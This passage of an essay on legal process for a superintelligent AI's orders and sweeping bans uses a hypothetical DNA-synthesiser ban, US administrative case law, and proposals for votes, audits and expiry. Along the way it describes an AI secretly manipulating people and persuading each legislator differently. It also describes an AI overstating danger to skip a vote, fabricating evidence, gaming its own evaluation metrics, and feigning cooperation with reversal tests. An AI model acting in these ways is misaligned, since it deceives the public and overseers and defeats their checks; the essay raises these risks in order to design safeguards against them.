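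The second pattern is worse if the harm grows faster than the number of people. If 50 laboratories out of 1,000 wrongly lose their synthesisers, the others can take over their urgent work, but if all 1,000 lose them, nobody can. No laboratory would still have a machine to show what the others were missing, either. But the AI could correct the mistake for everyone by changing one rule.

A superintelligence's individual orders might not be independent of one another. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which officials build many legal AI systems on a few models and the same flaw appears in all of them. If the AI misunderstands viral fragments, it could wrongly accuse hundreds of scientists in separate orders, though it would still leave alone anyone who had never bought such a fragment.

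People can often avoid an individual order by behaving differently. If scientists know that the AI bars people for ordering restricted fragments, they can stop ordering them or ask for approval first. Under the equipment ban, however, careful and careless owners alike lose their machines. An owner could move to a country without the ban, unless the AI's rules applied worldwide.

A targeted person also usually knows that something has happened to her. The biologist can complain and find a lawyer, and if the AI was wrong, the government knows whom to compensate. Patients who would have benefited from research that the ban prevented lack these advantages. Suppose the ban delays a treatment by three years, and the disease kills 10,300 people in that time instead of 10,000. Nobody can say which 300 would have lived, and their families probably don't know that a rule about laboratory equipment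 contributed to the deaths.

Hayek noticed a similar problem in economic planning. He wrote that when employers and workers in an industry agree to restrict output at consumers' expense, planners usually disregard or underestimate the loss because it is spread over thousands or millions of people. A loss of $100 million divided among five million people is $20 each, which is too little for anyone to hire a lawyer over.

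People could miss the change altogether if the AI altered background conditions without announcing a rule. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules and then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", though he added that he must not program this preference of his directly into an AI. Later generations might mistake even well-meant rules of this kind for facts of nature, which nobody chose, and never think to object to them. In the discussion that followed, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that many people would see the creation of an AI to take over the world as an act of war, however good its values were.

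### Small steps

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people could design a superintelligence to doubt its own judgment, disrupt as little as possible and avoid acting alone. Even when it thinks a measure is best, he says, it should test it and seek others' approval, then take a small step and wait to see what happens. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students but accepts that one of them could be right about a passage.

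Schwitzgebel criticises the idea that anyone should bring about whatever outcome they calculate is best. If one agent can do this alone, a single dissenter can override the other 99 percent. Suppose the equipment ban is a bad idea, and each of 20 AI systems has an independent 5 percent chance of favoring it. The chance that the ban is imposed is about 64 percent if any one system can impose it, and practically zero if eleven must agree. Requiring agreement would not protect against a flaw that all 20 shared, so it matters that Schwitzgebel wants approval from humans as well as from AI systems with different designs and goals.

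He draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, who thought sudden changes to long-established institutions had consequences nobody could foresee. A superintelligence might face the same difficulty. To predict what another superintelligence will do, it might have to reproduce all of the other's reasoning, which could take more computing power than it has.

This advice favors the laboratory order over the equipment ban, since one order is a smaller step. It would also allow a ban that began with one type of machine or in one region. Researchers there could report what they had lost, and laboratories elsewhere would provide a comparison. The losses would become clear fairly soon, but the benefits would not, because engineered outbreaks are rare. If an attack were imminent, waiting might be more dangerous than acting.

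Small steps can also conflict with Hayek's and Fuller's demand for stable rules. A laboratory may not want to buy a $50,000 synthesiser if the AI might ban it next year, or to throw one away if the AI might permit it again. The AI could reduce this uncertainty by announcing when each trial would end, but couldn't remove it, because a trial is useful only if its result can change the rule.

A cautious AI might still act in secret. Schwitzgebel suggests that a superintelligence influenced by Daoism might leave people alone, much as a nature lover leaves wild animals alone. A reader, Jared Harris, worried that it might end up manipulating people invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. An AI could make many small changes, each easy to reverse, without telling anyone.

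### The order and the ban compared

| | Laboratory order | Equipment ban |
|---|---|---|
| Burden per person | Usually heavy: the AI accuses her and stops her from buying equipment | Usually lighter: owners lose a machine but face no accusation |
| Number burdened | The biologist and people who rely on her work | All owners and would-be owners, and people who rely on their work |
| Chance of exit | She could have avoided it by acting differently, if she knew the rule and the AI has its facts right | Good conduct does not help, though owners may still be able to use a supplier |
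| Visibility | Clear to her, but others may never hear of it | The ban is clear to everyone, but much of the lost research is not |
| Reversibility | The AI can withdraw it in a day, though suspicion may remain | Repeal does not bring back destroyed machines or closed factories |

The ban's only clear advantage is that it usually burdens each person less. But a scientist who has built her career around her synthesiser may lose more from the ban than the biologist would lose from the order if the biologist had only considered buying one.

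Suppose the order costs the biologist $200,000 in lost work and damage to her reputation, and the ban costs each of a million owners $10,000. Each owner loses one-twentieth as much as the biologist, but the ban costs $10 billion in total. The AI could issue 50,000 such orders before they cost as much as the ban. If stopping 1,000 dangerous people would prevent outbreaks as well as the ban does, the orders would cost $200 million.

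The best argument for the ban is privacy. To find those 1,000 people, the AI might have to watch what all the other owners buy and what they do in their laboratories, whereas to enforce the ban it would mainly need to know who had a machine. On the same figures, though, the two approaches would cost the same only if surveillance were as bad for each of the million owners as losing $9,800. Some owners might dislike it that much, but others would gladly accept it to keep their machines, and the AI would have to ask them to find out.

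Owners would not necessarily be due less process just because the ban intruded less on each of them. A smaller loss makes a separate hearing for each owner less valuable, but one review of the ban could protect all of them, just as one examination of a benefits system's code could protect all its recipients. If a mistaken ban would cause $10 billion in losses, a $5 million review with one chance in a thousand of stopping it would prevent an expected loss of $10 million.

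General rules and fair procedure protect people in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the rule of law's requirements for hearings, legal representation and reasons for decisions from its requirements for the form of rules, and says "Each needs the other." *Rule of Law a Basic Account* likewise lists generality separately from people's opportunity to argue about how a rule applies to them. Even if a ban on synthesisers were clear and general, someone whose machine the AI had mistaken for one would still need a hearing.

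Yudkowsky and Hayek preferred general rules because people can understand them and plan around them. Whether the owners of synthesisers can plan around the ban depends on how much notice they have, what their suppliers charge and which experiments they have already begun. If the AI does not let them explain this before the ban takes effect, it may greatly underestimate how much the ban interferes with their lives.

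## Process for sweeping interventions

If a federal agency proposed to ban benchtop synthesisers today, the owners could tell it what the ban would cost them before it took effect. *Bi-Metallic* gives them no right to do so, but the Administrative Procedure Act does. Under the Act, an agency adopting a general rule normally has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anybody, explain and publish the final rule, and wait at least thirty days before it takes effect. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to set it aside.

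These steps can catch serious mistakes, as they did in a dispute about smoked fish. Around 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a rule to prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Processors would have to heat hot-smoked fish to 180 degrees Fahrenheit for half an hour, or to 150 degrees if the fish contained more salt. People in the trade commented that so much heat would ruin whitefish, and that the FDA should set separate requirements for each species. The FDA adopted the rule without properly answering these comments or publishing the studies it relied on. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the Second Circuit appeals court refused to let the FDA enforce the rule against a company that smoked whitefish.

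The FDA knew more about bacteria than the fish smokers did, but the smokers knew better what happens to a whitefish at 180 degrees. Davis would have expected the agency to know this at least as well as they did, because it is a general fact rather than one about a particular company. The FDA had to publish its proposal, so the smokers could point out the problem. It also had to give reasons, which let a court see that it had not addressed their point. The thirty-day wait gives people time to adapt to a rule they could not change, or to sue.

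Judges review whether the agency considered the important problems and explained its choice rationally, not whether the rule is wise. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside the repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency can adopt a rule that nearly every commenter opposes if it has addressed their arguments.

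### If AI writes every document

If AI systems drafted the proposed ban, wrote most of the comments on it, answered them and compiled the record for the court, every step would still take place but might catch far fewer errors.

People mostly comment on the options in front of them. If the proposal compares the ban with three obviously worse alternatives, perhaps nobody will mention letting owners keep their machines under remote inspection. Human agencies also compare their proposals with weak alternatives, but a superintelligence could predict much better which alternatives would make its own choice look good.

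Fake comments are already a problem. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than seven million that one college student had submitted under invented names. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments, not count votes, so a million copies of one argument should have no more effect than a single copy. Copies can bury the one comment about whitefish, but a superintelligence could find it easily. False evidence is a more serious problem. An AI could invent 200 laboratories that had all given up their synthesisers without trouble, each with a plausible account of its work. Someone would have to check that the laboratories existed before the agency relied on them.

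Inviting comments is an easy way for a superintelligence to find out whether it has overlooked something. The whitefish objection came from people the FDA had not thought to ask, and an AI could miss an objection in the same way. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider whether a superintelligence could instead gather every useful piece of evidence by itself and learn people's preferences by watching them. If it could, they suggest, political participation would no longer improve decisions, although it might still have value in itself.

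Replies to comments would be much less informative if an AI wrote them. The FDA's silence exposed its mistake, but an AI would answer every comment, and it could write a polite and convincing reply even to a correct objection. Reviewers could instead check whether any comment had changed the rule. They could also submit a few comments whose merits they already knew, such as a sound objection based on an unpublished experiment, and see whether the AI accepted the sound ones. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes that public rulebooks for AI systems come with stable logs of every change. The owners could use such a log to see at least whether their comments had made a difference.

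The thirty-day wait before a rule takes effect would also protect people less if the AI could achieve the rule's aim during that time. For example, it might persuade the only manufacturer to close. A judge who later reviewed the ban would read a record that the AI had compiled, without obvious gaps like those in the FDA's record.

The statute might not apply to everything the AI did. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2019) report on a survey of about 150 federal departments and agencies. They found the law unclear on whether an agency must use notice and comment before it adopts an algorithm, and no agency had then done so. They see a stronger case for requiring it when the software leaves officials little real discretion or shifts benefits from one group to another, and a weaker case when the software is used to find lawbreakers, who could read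 about it and learn to evade it.

On these criteria, the AI's formula for individual purchase limits is a hard case, since it is used both to divide research supplies among millions of people and to look for attackers. The equipment ban is easier because it is an ordinary written rule. But the owners might lose their right to comment if Congress gave the president the power to impose the AI's ban and he issued it himself. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act.

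### Acting before hearing anyone

In December 1908, six months after it decided *Londoner*, the Supreme Court explained when officials may act against one person before holding a hearing. A Chicago ordinance allowed health inspectors to seize and destroy spoiled food without a hearing. Inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse because they thought it had spoiled. The company refused, and the city stopped deliveries to and from the warehouse.

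In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago*, the Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing before destroying the poultry. The owner could sue the inspectors afterwards, who would then have to convince a jury that the food was unfit. The company had argued that the city could safely have held a hearing first because nobody would have eaten the poultry while it stayed in the freezer. This was a good argument, but the Court left it to the legislature to decide when a danger was too urgent for a hearing.

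The same argument applies to a synthesiser. If officials lock the machine in a storeroom, they can hear its owner before they destroy it. A later lawsuit would also protect her less than one protected the owner of the poultry. She cannot collect damages from an AI, and modern law often excuses officials from paying for reasonable mistakes. Congress would probably have to set up a fund for people whom the AI had wronged.

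*Bowles v. Willingham* (1944) concerned a wartime program that controlled rents across large areas. Mrs. Willingham owned three apartments in Macon, Georgia, first rented out in the summer of 1943. The local rent director told her he planned to lower the rents because they were higher than rents for comparable homes had been in April 1941. She sent him written objections, which he rejected. She then went to court, arguing among other things that the statute gave landlords no proper hearing before their rents were lowered.

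She lost, and Justice William Douglas, who would dissent in the boxcar case almost thirty years later, relied on *Bi-Metallic* to explain why. Congress could have fixed rents itself without hearing any landlords, he reasoned, so it could let an agency do the same. He added that a country at war might have to act without first allowing "the luxury of litigation". Landlords could challenge an order afterwards, first before the price administrator and then in a special court.

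The comparison with Congress is weak because the order set rents for three particular apartments by comparing them with others, much as Denver's board had assessed particular lots. The war is a better explanation, because rents were rising quickly in towns full of defense workers, and if one landlord could delay an order, the others could too.

Spoiled poultry is dangerous for a few days and a war eventually ends, but the risk of an engineered outbreak may never go away. If that risk alone let the AI act first, it would never have to hear anyone beforehand. A better test would be whether the danger is likely to grow much in the time a hearing takes. Chicago might have needed weeks to arrange a hearing for the warehouse, but if the AI can hear the biologist within hours, it will rarely have a good reason to act first.

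### Pennsylvania closes its businesses

The closest modern example to the equipment ban is Pennsylvania's COVID-19 shutdown. On March 19, 2020, Governor Tom Wolf ordered every business that was not "life-sustaining" to close its premises, though people could still work from home. His officials sorted businesses by industry, using the Census Bureau's classification and federal advice about critical infrastructure. A business that thought it had been misclassified could ask for a waiver.

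Businesses sent in more than 42,000 waiver requests. The state granted about 6,000, refused about twice as many, and told many other applicants that they did not need one. Eugene DePasquale, the state's auditor general, later found at least 500 cases in which officials had changed their answer to an applicant, but it is not known how many of the unchanged answers were also wrong.

Five petitioners challenged the order in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. One was the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature (not the actor). The committee complained that it had lost the use of its office while his opponent, the incumbent, kept hers. It applied for a waiver on March 31, and the state refused three days later. A golf course had applied on March 23 and still had no answer when the court ruled on April 13. Kathy Gregory, an estate agent, could not apply because she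 could work only through her broker, who would not ask for a waiver. The state had already moved the other two petitioners, a laundry and a land company, out of the closed category.

Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Upholds Business Closure Order* notes that the court divided four to three. Writing for the majority in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, Donohue (2020) applied the *Mathews* balancing test and held that the governor did not have to hear businesses before closing them, because hearing every business on the list would have delayed the order by "weeks, months, or even years". But she rejected the state's claim that it owed them no process afterwards. Due process applies even in an emergency, though a quick and simple procedure may be enough.

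The waivers met that standard. Donohue thought "waiver" was the wrong word, since the state was checking whether it had misclassified a business, not excusing anyone from the order. Applicants had to show that they belonged in one of the critical categories or supplied something that a life-sustaining business needed. She also held that people generally cannot complain about a lack of process if they have not used the procedure available to them, which weakened Gregory's claim.

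Chief Justice Thomas Saylor, joined by two colleagues, dissented in part. He agreed that the governor had the power to issue the order, but he was not convinced that such decisions should be exempt from court review. The majority had stressed that the closures were temporary, but Saylor replied that they might be permanent for a business that could not survive the lost income. On May 6, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to suspend the order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

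In *Hartman v. Acton* (2020), the owner of a bridal shop argued that Ohio should have given her a hearing about its closure order. A federal trial judge there applied the principle from *Bi-Metallic* and refused to block the order. The judge reasoned that she had no right to a hearing because the order covered a general class of businesses and did not single out her shop.

Both courts let the closures continue, but their reasoning would affect synthesiser owners differently. Under the Ohio judge's reasoning, owners would have no right to hearings under a general measure, however fast the AI could hold them. Donohue rejected earlier hearings because of the delay they would cause. That reason would not apply to an AI that could consider 42,000 requests overnight, although owners would still need a few days to write them. Pennsylvania's approach seems better where a general order sorts people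 into categories, because the right category can depend on facts about an individual business, such as whether a laundry washes hospital sheets.

### Individual exceptions

Under the equipment ban, exceptions would replace the most useful part of a hearing. Their main weakness is that people can use them only if the criteria cover the right facts. The golf course argued that people could play safely outdoors, as they did in Ohio. That may have been true, but a waiver depended on whether the course was life-sustaining, and it plainly was not. Its real complaint was about the rule, and the state changed the rule on May 1, letting all golf courses reopen.

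The AI could avoid part of this problem by basing exceptions on danger instead of the type of laboratory. If it exempted only hospitals, an owner in a university could not get an exemption by showing that her machine makes only harmless fragments. The AI should also let people apply for themselves when somebody else holds the licence, so that nobody is in Gregory's position. When many owners make the same argument, the AI should reconsider the rule as well as deciding their requests.

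Exceptions also create opportunities for attackers, who can apply like anyone else. In a real emergency, considering requests first would delay the intervention. The AI could instead follow the same order as Pennsylvania, first stopping everyone from using their machines, then returning the machines as it approved each request.

### A vote by people

Exceptions would not help an owner who thinks the extra safety is not worth the lost research. She needs some power over the people, or the AI, that made that choice. Abiri makes a similar point about social media companies. Meta set up a court-like board to review some of its decisions to remove posts. The board can make those decisions fairer, but it does not justify Meta having so much power over public speech. An AI could likewise run an excellent comment process without having any right to make the decision.

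Congress could restore some political control by voting on the AI's sweeping measures. The Congressional Review Act already lets Congress cancel a new agency rule by passing a resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and the rule survives if Congress does nothing. The House of Representatives has passed several versions of the REINS Act, a bill under which major new rules would generally need Congress's approval before they took effect. If voters could not remove the AI, requiring approval would be far more useful than a power to cancel, because a measure would fail unless elected officials chose it.

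The AI could be what Bostrom and colleagues call a "super-persuader", a system that could argue so skillfully that nearly any unaided person would accept nearly any deal. Consent would then mean very little, and people would need protections like those the law now gives children. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal for her.

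Legislators could have such advisers too, preferably from different developers, but the AI might persuade an adviser less capable than itself. A cruder precaution would be to make the AI present its case once, in writing and in public, and forbid it to talk privately with legislators. Otherwise it could give each of the 535 members of Congress a different argument, and nobody else could check them all. Legislators might also approve everything out of habit. Congress passes only a few hundred laws in two years, so it could not seriously consider a thousand measures a month. Legislators would have to reserve their votes for the largest measures, and somebody other than the AI should decide which those are.

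A vote also takes time. Suppose the ban would lower the yearly chance of an engineered outbreak from 2 percent to 1 percent, and an outbreak would cost $500 billion. Waiting 60 days for a vote then adds about 0.16 percentage points to the chance of an outbreak, at an expected cost of about $820 million. Suppose also that the ban has a 20 percent chance of being a $10 billion mistake, and that Congress would stop half of such mistakes and approve every good ban. The vote then saves an expected $1 billion, slightly more than the delay costs. But if the AI has evidence of a planned attack that has a 5 percent chance of happening within 60 days unless the ban starts now, the expected cost of waiting is $25 billion.

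In the second case the AI should act first, and Congress should vote soon afterwards. But the 5 percent would probably be the AI's own estimate, so it could avoid an earlier vote by overstating the danger. Its past warnings would be hard to check, because if every warning leads to a ban, people would expect no attack whether or not the warnings were accurate. The best protection is to limit what the AI can do in an emergency. It could stop people from using their machines for 60 days, but only Congress could authorise destroying the machines.

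### Checking the AI's facts and judgment

Independent reviewers could do some of what a neutral judge and cross-examination do at an ordinary hearing. Anaconda, for example, wanted to question someone about the single air sample behind its emissions limit. Reviewers could ask the AI such questions on behalf of every owner at once, with access to its data and enough money to repeat the important tests.

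Engstrom and Ho consider a permanent board, including senior agency staff, outside academics and representatives of affected groups, that could examine an agency's AI tools both before and after adoption. They reject it as the main solution because it would take up the time of scarce experts and might know too little about how the tools worked. This lack of knowledge would be a much worse problem with a superintelligence, especially when it used forecasts to justify an intervention.

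The reviewers, not the AI, should also decide in advance what counts as success. Engstrom and Ho describe the case of Sunnyvale, a California city that President Clinton praised in 1993 for measuring everything its government did. When the city's overall performance index fell, officials changed how much each measure counted, and when that did not help, they dropped the index. An AI that chose its own measures could also skew the evaluation, and much less obviously, because it could predict which measures would improve.

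Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies have people decide a random sample of cases the old way, instead of relying on a board. The Social Security Administration, for example, has software that looks for mistakes in draft disability decisions. It could switch the software off for some randomly chosen cases and compare the results with the rest. Random selection means the two groups should differ only by chance and in whether anyone used the software. The agency would also keep some staff who could still do the work without it.

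Comparisons like these can also show whether human oversight is independent. Suppose officials who see the AI's recommendation approve 98 percent of its orders against scientists, while officials who decide similar cases without seeing it would approve only 70 percent. The first group is probably deferring to the AI in many cases it would otherwise have decided differently. Those officials may be right to defer, but it would mean their approval is not an independent check.

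Re-examining a sample of cases gives people back some of the experience they lose when an AI takes over a whole field. It is less useful for catching rare mistakes. If the AI wrongs one scientist in 10,000 and officials re-examine 500 cases, there is about a 95 percent chance that the sample contains no mistakes. The AI may also be right when the officials disagree with it.

In Engstrom and Ho's examples, sampling does little harm because the people in the sample merely go without the new software. In epidemic prevention, a human mistake in a sampled case could release someone who was planning an attack. To prevent this, the AI's order could stay in force while officials decided the case separately, and a serious disagreement could lead to a full hearing. This would not delay the AI in an emergency, but the officials might take less care if they knew their decision had no immediate effect.

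A ban is a single decision, so nobody can take a random sample of it. The method would work for requests for exceptions, for orders like the one against the biologist, and for disputes about individual purchase limits. Engstrom and Ho think Congress, the president or the courts could make agencies use it. They doubt that many agencies would use it voluntarily, since an agency has more reason to advertise an AI's successes than to look for its failures.

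### Trials, expiry and reversal

Officials could instead test the ban on a sample of owners before applying it to everyone. They could draw one percent of owners by lot, ban their machines for a year, and compare their research with that of the other owners. This would provide much of the information about the ban's harms that individual hearings would otherwise supply, and would reveal harms that no owner had predicted. The lottery would also prevent the AI from choosing the owners it disliked.

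The trial would provide almost no evidence about the benefit. If a full ban would prevent one outbreak a century, a ban on one percent of the machines might prevent one in 10,000 years. An attacker could also use one of the other machines. In an emergency, the trial would leave 99 percent of the danger in place, so it is suitable only when the AI can safely wait.

Automatic expiry would work even if the ban began at once. The ban's supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew it, instead of the owners having to persuade Congress to repeal it. This gives voters back some of the power that Holmes assumed they had. However, people often renew emergency measures without much thought. Rost contrasts modern emergencies with Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC during a military crisis. His term could have lasted six months, but he finished the job in sixteen days and resigned.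 Rost attributes such success to social pressure and to the consequences a dictator faced for staying. When these weaken, emergency powers tend to grow and last.

Pennsylvania's experience was closer to the modern pattern. In *DeVito*, Donohue noted that the emergency would lapse after ninety days unless the governor renewed it, and that the legislature could end it at any time. Governor Wolf renewed it in June. The legislature voted to end it a few days later, but in *Wolf v. Scarnati* (2020) the same court held that the governor could veto that decision. In May 2021 voters changed the state constitution so that an emergency declaration would end after 21 days unless the legislature extended it. The AI's emergency measures should also end unless the legislature extends them, because an expiry date does little to limit a ban that the AI can renew by itself. Even then, laboratories would face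 the uncertainty that any temporary rule creates.

Letting the ban expire or repealing it would help little if the machines no longer existed. Officials could store the machines for the first few years and regularly test whether the ban could be reversed in practice. For example, they might lift it in one state for a month, return the machines and see whether laboratories could resume their work. They should also check that the AI had not kept the ban going by other means, such as expensive insurance or slow import permits.

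Still, a successful test does not prove that a real reversal would succeed. The AI might cooperate with a month-long test in one state because it knew that the ban would return. Storing the machines is also risky, since a thief could steal a thousand of them from one warehouse. If officials received intelligence that somebody might be planning such a theft, they might have to destroy the machines before Congress voted.

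Each of these protections is fairly weak alone, and some depend on others. A vote protects people better if independent reviewers have checked the AI's facts, and expiry is more useful if the machines can still be returned. Using all of them for every measure would be far too slow, so people should reserve the full set for measures that affect many people, are hard to reverse and leave time to think.

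### Process for the four test cases

In the table, "law" means rules that bind federal officials now and that courts would probably apply if an agency used the AI to act. "Proposal" means a protection that current law does not generally require. "Unsettled" means that courts disagree or have not resolved the question.

| | Before action | During action | After action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory order | Law: notice of the reasons and a chance to answer, unless the danger is too urgent. Proposal: a human reviewer who can question the AI. | Law: a prompt hearing if the AI acted first. Proposal: officials store any machine they seize until the hearing ends. | Law: review by a court. Proposal: people decide a random sample of such orders again, and a fund pays for mistakes. |
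| Equipment ban | Law: a published proposal, comments, reasons and a thirty-day wait, unless the agency has good cause to skip them. Proposal: independent tests, a trial and a vote in Congress. In an emergency, the AI may only suspend use for 60 days. | Proposal: exceptions for owners whose machines are not dangerous, and storage instead of destruction. | Law: review by a court. Proposal: the ban expires unless Congress renews it, and officials regularly test whether they can reverse it. |
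| Foreseen ban | Law: the same steps as for the equipment ban. Unsettled: hearings for the twelve laboratories. Proposal: hear all twelve, and test whether the AI chose its limit to catch them. | Proposal: the laboratories stop using their machines but keep them until the hearings end. | Law: review by a court. Proposal: reviewers check whether the AI later changes the limit to suit a laboratory it favors. |
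| Individual limits | Unsettled: whether the agency must invite comments on the formula. Proposal: comments on the objective, the kinds of data and a range for each figure. | Law, by inference from *Londoner* and the Idaho case: a notice that each person can use, and a chance to correct her data. Proposal: a monthly deadline, so that the AI can decide related complaints together. | Law: review by a court. Proposal: people decide a random sample of disputes, and the AI extends each correction to everyone with the same problem. |
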